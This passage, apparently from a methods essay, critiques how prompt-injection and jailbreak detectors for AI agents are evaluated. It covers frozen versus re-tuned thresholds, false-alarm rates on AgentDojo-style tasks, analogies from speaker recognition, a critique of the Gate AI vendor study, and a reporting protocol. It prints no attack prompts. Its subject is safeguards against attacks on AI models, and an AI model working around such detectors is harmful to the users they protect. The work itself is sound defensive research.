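Detector rankings by FPR at the default threshold may even transfer between benchmarks better than rankings by TPR at a 1% FPR. Liu ranked fifteen detectors by each measure on AgentDojo and τ-bench and compared the orders with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.67 for FPR but 0.28 for TPR, which is too low to distinguish from chance with so few detectors. A team could therefore learn from one agent benchmark which detectors are likely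 to raise too many false alarms on another, but not which would catch the most attacks.

Those false alarms are serious in an agent because one flagged tool output can stop a whole task. At its default threshold, ProtectAI-v2 flags only 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would block 69.1% of the 97 tasks. A table that listed only the TPR at a 1% FPR would omit these figures.

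### The case for resetting

A fixed threshold can make a detector that ranks texts almost perfectly look useless. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives a clear example in DeFuse, a detector that splits each document into windows and flags the document if any window scores above the threshold. If a harmless window has a chance p of raising a false alarm, and the windows are independent, a document with N windows has an FPR of

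1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p, the false positive rate per window, is 1%, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows has an FPR of 98%. Yet DeFuse's AUROC at that length is 0.998, barely below its value for short emails. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it catches nearly every attack, but its FPR rises with document length. The paper concludes that F1 at a fixed threshold measures threshold placement rather than detection quality.

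This goes a little too far. F1 depends on both, and an operator who installs the detector with a threshold of 0.5 really does get the false alarms. (The 98% is also probably too high for real documents, since neighbouring windows share a subject and a style.) But the example does show that a researcher should freeze the rule for choosing a threshold, which need not be a single number. To keep the FPR per document at a, the rate per window has to be

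1 − (1 − a)^(1/N),

or 0.0025% for 402 windows and a 1% budget. The software knows N before it scores anything, so a developer can adopt this formula in advance and test it frozen. The difficulty is estimating such an extreme quantile, because only about one harmless window in 40,000 lies beyond it. Setting separate thresholds on whole documents of different lengths may be more practical.

Fixed thresholds also make detectors hard to compare. *PIDS-Bench* tuned its own detectors on validation data but ran most outside detectors at their default of 0.5. It therefore does not compare F1, TPR or FPR between the two groups, since a difference might come only from the thresholds. A threshold's value can also be nearly arbitrary. The five DeBERTa runs had thresholds ranging from 0.01 to 0.904, yet the standard deviation of their F1 on the ordinary test set was only 0.0008.

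Finally, some products are meant to have their thresholds reset. According to Goehausen and Sousa, the company Lakera tunes its detector for each new customer. Goehausen and Sousa sell a competing detector, so their account needs some caution. If it is right, a test at an untuned threshold would understate how well the detector works for customers.

### What happens when researchers report both

The obvious reply is to report both results. Here is how that would look when all scores in the normal-distribution example fall by 1.

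| Threshold | Data used to choose it | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326, frozen | Harmless source texts | 0.04% | 37% |
| 1.326, reset for a 1% FPR | Ample harmless target texts, none of them in the test | 1% | 75% |

Readers need both rows to see that the classifier still works but its threshold is wrong. From the frozen row alone, they would conclude that the detector can no longer recognise most attacks, and they might pay for retraining it doesn't need. If they saw only the reset row, they would conclude that the shift did no harm and install the detector with its original threshold, which would miss 63% of attacks.

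Readers can also use the pair to tell this placement failure from a ranking failure, in which the TPR would stay low after the threshold reset and the operator would need a better classifier.

Reporting results at both thresholds is less useful when the paper doesn't say how many target texts were used to reset the threshold. Operators rarely have ample target texts, and the result depends heavily on the number. With 1,000 harmless target texts, the reset threshold in the example would give a TPR between 67% and 80% in nine cases out of ten. With 200, the range is 53% to 84%. If a paper reports 75% without the number of labels, that figure is what an operator with unlimited data would get.

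A published result that uses a re-tuned threshold should also name the labelled data used for tuning. *PIDS-Bench* re-tuned ProtectAI-v2 on its own validation data, which lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.002. On the ordinary test set, the TPR rose from 85.8% to 91.3% and F1 from 0.90 to 0.93. But the FPR also rose, from 21.6% to 32.2% on harmless prompts designed to resemble attacks and from 45% to 66% on harmless prompts with altered formatting. The new threshold is a reset threshold for the ordinary test set but a frozen one for the two sets of harmless prompts.

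Resetting the threshold separately on every test set is also a problem, because a detector with sixteen thresholds for sixteen benchmarks corresponds to a real system only if the software can identify which benchmark a prompt resembles. Software can usually distinguish one language from another, or tool outputs from chat, but it can't feasibly distinguish two collections of jailbreaks.

A paper should report results at both the frozen and the reset threshold, provided that it states where the target labels came from and how many there were. Authors should also choose the main result before testing, because otherwise they will tend to put the better one in the abstract. For a claim about a product, the main result should use the frozen threshold, unless the product includes a reset. For a claim that one way of building classifiers ranks texts better than another, it makes more sense to reset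 both classifiers' thresholds to the same budget.

### Actual and minimum cost in speaker recognition

Researchers in speaker recognition, who build systems to decide whether a known person is speaking in a recording, have reported a similar pair of figures for decades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs regular evaluations in which the plan fixes the price of each error and the prevalence of true matches before anyone sees the test data. In the terms of prompt attacks, the cost is

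cost = π × (cost of a miss) × (miss rate) + (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × FPR.

The actual cost uses a threshold fixed without the test answers. The minimum cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test set, so it is an oracle figure. In NIST's 2016 plan, participants submitted scores that were supposed to be log-likelihood ratios, and NIST calculated the threshold from the stated costs and prevalence. A system whose scores were on the wrong scale therefore had a higher actual cost.

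The table applies this to the normal-distribution example, with one attack per 1,000 texts and a miss weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. The preset threshold is 2.27, which minimizes the loss before the shift. Losses are scaled so that letting every text through has a loss of 1.

| Change | Actual cost | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
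| Only attack scores fall by 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The gap between the columns is the extra cost of a badly placed threshold, and the minimum cost is the cost at the best possible threshold. Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-Independent Evaluation of Speaker Detection*, extended the idea from one pair of costs to a range. They compare the cost of a system's scores with the lowest cost that any order-preserving remapping of those scores could achieve on the test data, and attribute the difference to calibration.

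Prompt-attack researchers could easily report both the actual and the minimum cost, but they would first have to agree on the cost of each type of error and the prevalence of attacks. Small test sets also inflate the gap between the two measures. The threshold that gives the minimum cost is chosen on the test data, so chance alone makes the minimum a little lower than the actual cost, even without distribution shift.

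Face anti-spoofing, the detection of photographs, videos or masks held up to a camera, offers a simpler precedent. A common procedure sets the threshold on a development set, at the point where the two error rates are equal, and then reports the average of the two rates on a separate test set. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Can Face Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures Work in a Real World Scenario?*, carried the threshold from one dataset to another and found much higher errors than within a dataset. This is effectively a frozen-threshold test, but the average doesn't show which error has grown. For example, the frozen row in the table of frozen and reset thresholds has an average error of about 32%, which doesn't show that the system has almost stopped raising alarms.

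### Gate AI's two kinds of threshold

Goehausen and Sousa evaluated their company's detector, Gate AI, on 12,111 texts, and their evaluation shows how much the choice of threshold can change a comparison. They criticise other evaluations for tuning thresholds to each dataset and for not disclosing operating points. Their own main results use a single threshold, the one with the best F1 among those with a pooled FPR of at most 1%.

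At this threshold, Gate AI has a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 1.0%, compared with 98.9% and 4.2% at 0.5. F1 is higher at 0.5 (98.7% against 97.4%) because about 73% of the texts are attacks, an estimate based on the paper's F1 for flagging everything. If one text in 1,000 were an attack, precision would be about 9% at the stricter threshold and 2% at 0.5, so capping the FPR was sensible.

Using one threshold everywhere prevents tuning the threshold to each dataset, and it shows where the classifier performs poorly. The FPR is 2.7% on NotInject, well above the pooled FPR, and F1 is only 80.2% on BIPIA and 74.6% on ilion-bench, which has an unusual role-playing structure.

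The single-threshold results do not show that the threshold would transfer to new data. Goehausen and Sousa used five-fold cross-validation split by row, so every benchmark contributed to both the training and the threshold. They also contradict themselves about how they chose the threshold, saying in one passage that they searched the same held-out predictions that produce the results and in another that they used separate validation data. The sampling error is probably small either way, because a 1% FPR on roughly 3,260 harmless texts has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Testing on benchmarks that were also used for training and for setting the threshold is the more serious limit. The deployed model has also had further training on internal data, so even the single-threshold results don't measure the system that customers use.

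When another paper had published a competitor's FPR on a benchmark, Goehausen and Sousa changed Gate AI's threshold to match that FPR on the same benchmark before comparing the two. This is sound because a detector with an FPR of 10% should catch more attacks than one with an FPR of 1%. The table shows F1 in percent for four of these comparisons.

| Benchmark | Competitor | FPR used for matching | Gate AI, single threshold | Gate AI, re-tuned | Competitor's F1 |
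|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | Lakera Guard | 0.7% | 90.8 | 88.7 | 82.3 |
| GenTel jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 1% (assumed) | 97.6 | 98.5 | 86.8 |
| ilion-bench | Lakera Guard | 29.5% | 74.6 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| BIPIA | JavelinGuard | 0.0% | 80.2 | 91.9 | 88.0 |

On ilion-bench and BIPIA, the detector that loses before re-tuning wins afterward. The ilion-bench win holds only at an FPR of 29.5%, which is unacceptable to anyone with a 1% limit. It shows which detector is better at Lakera Guard's operating point, but not which is better at a usable one.

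The BIPIA result rests on 125 texts. The two F1 scores are consistent with a set of 100 attacks and 25 harmless texts, where the classifier caught 67 attacks at the single threshold and 85 at the re-tuned one, with no false alarms at either. If that reconstruction is right, the single threshold was higher than necessary for BIPIA, and the re-tuned result reflects a real ability to rank attacks above harmless texts. But zero false alarms among 25 texts is compatible with a true FPR as high as 11%, so an FPR "matched" at 0.0% is weak evidence about the true rate.

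Goehausen and Sousa call choosing the threshold on the same rows they then score "double-dipping" and acknowledge that it slightly inflates Gate AI's results. Some of their bootstrap intervals choose the threshold again in each resample, which accounts for the uncertainty in that choice but doesn't remove the bias. They also mark three comparisons where Lakera Guard's FPR was unknown and they assumed 1%, so those comparisons aren't matched.

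For competitors other than Lakera Guard, the paper prints a matched result only if re-tuning improves Gate AI's score. It omits the line if every possible match would lower the score. The printed lines therefore can't show how Gate AI performs at matched FPRs in general, although the official rankings do use the single threshold. Goehausen and Sousa also used published figures for the competitors instead of running them. Those figures may come from other samples, versions or preprocessing, and equal FPRs on different harmless texts are not a true match.

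The single-threshold results are good evidence that one threshold can work across a mixture of known benchmarks. The matched results suggest that Gate AI ranks texts well on some of those benchmarks. Neither set of results shows that an operator running Gate AI and a competitor side by side would see the same advantage.

### A reporting protocol

Most of what a better evaluation needs is cheap, because it consists of decisions made in a certain order.

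1. Before scoring any test text, record the threshold rule, the false-positive budget, the harmless texts used and the resulting threshold. Record the detector's version, input format and length limit as well, and state which result will be the main one.
2. Apply the frozen threshold to all the test data and report the realized FPR for each harmless source and language, with the number of texts. For agents, add the share of tasks that a false alarm would stop.
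3. Report the TPR for each attack family at the same threshold, with the number of prompts and of distinct templates.
4. To report a reset threshold, first divide the target data into one sample for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. Keep near-copies, prompts from one template and texts from one user in the same sample. State how many labels the reset used and who supplied them, and report the FPR it actually produced on the test sample.
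5. Put oracle results in a separate row under that name.
6. To compare detectors, run them all on the same texts. Set each threshold on the same sample for the same budget, chosen because an operator might want it and not because a competitor happened to publish it.
7. Give intervals that include the uncertainty of the threshold.

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend several of these steps, including reporting realized FPR on realistic traffic and separate results for each attack family. For detectors that compare prompts with reference examples, they also recommend repeating the test with several sets of examples. They treat TPR as a measure of attack prompts detected, not harm prevented. When they manually checked 40 responses labeled harmful in HarmBench, only three met their stricter standard of actionable harm.

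The intervals take the most care, because the threshold is itself estimated from a sample. Suppose a researcher sets a threshold for a 1% FPR on 1,000 harmless texts and measures a TPR of 75% on 500 attacks. Treating the threshold as exact gives a 95% interval of about four percentage points either way. In the normal-distribution example, accounting for the threshold's sampling error widens this to about eight points either way. To calculate the wider interval, the researcher resamples the harmless texts, chooses the threshold again, resamples the test attacks and recalculates the TPR, repeating these steps a few thousand times. If many attacks share a template, the researcher has to resample whole templates instead of individual attacks.

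The wider interval describes how well a detector would do if someone set its threshold again in the same way. A buyer whose product comes with a stored threshold only needs to know how well that threshold performs, so the uncertainty from the test data is enough. Where detection changes as steeply with the FPR as MTK's detection of SAA prompts does on Llama-2, a plot of TPR against FPR around the budget would be more useful to an operator than any single rate.
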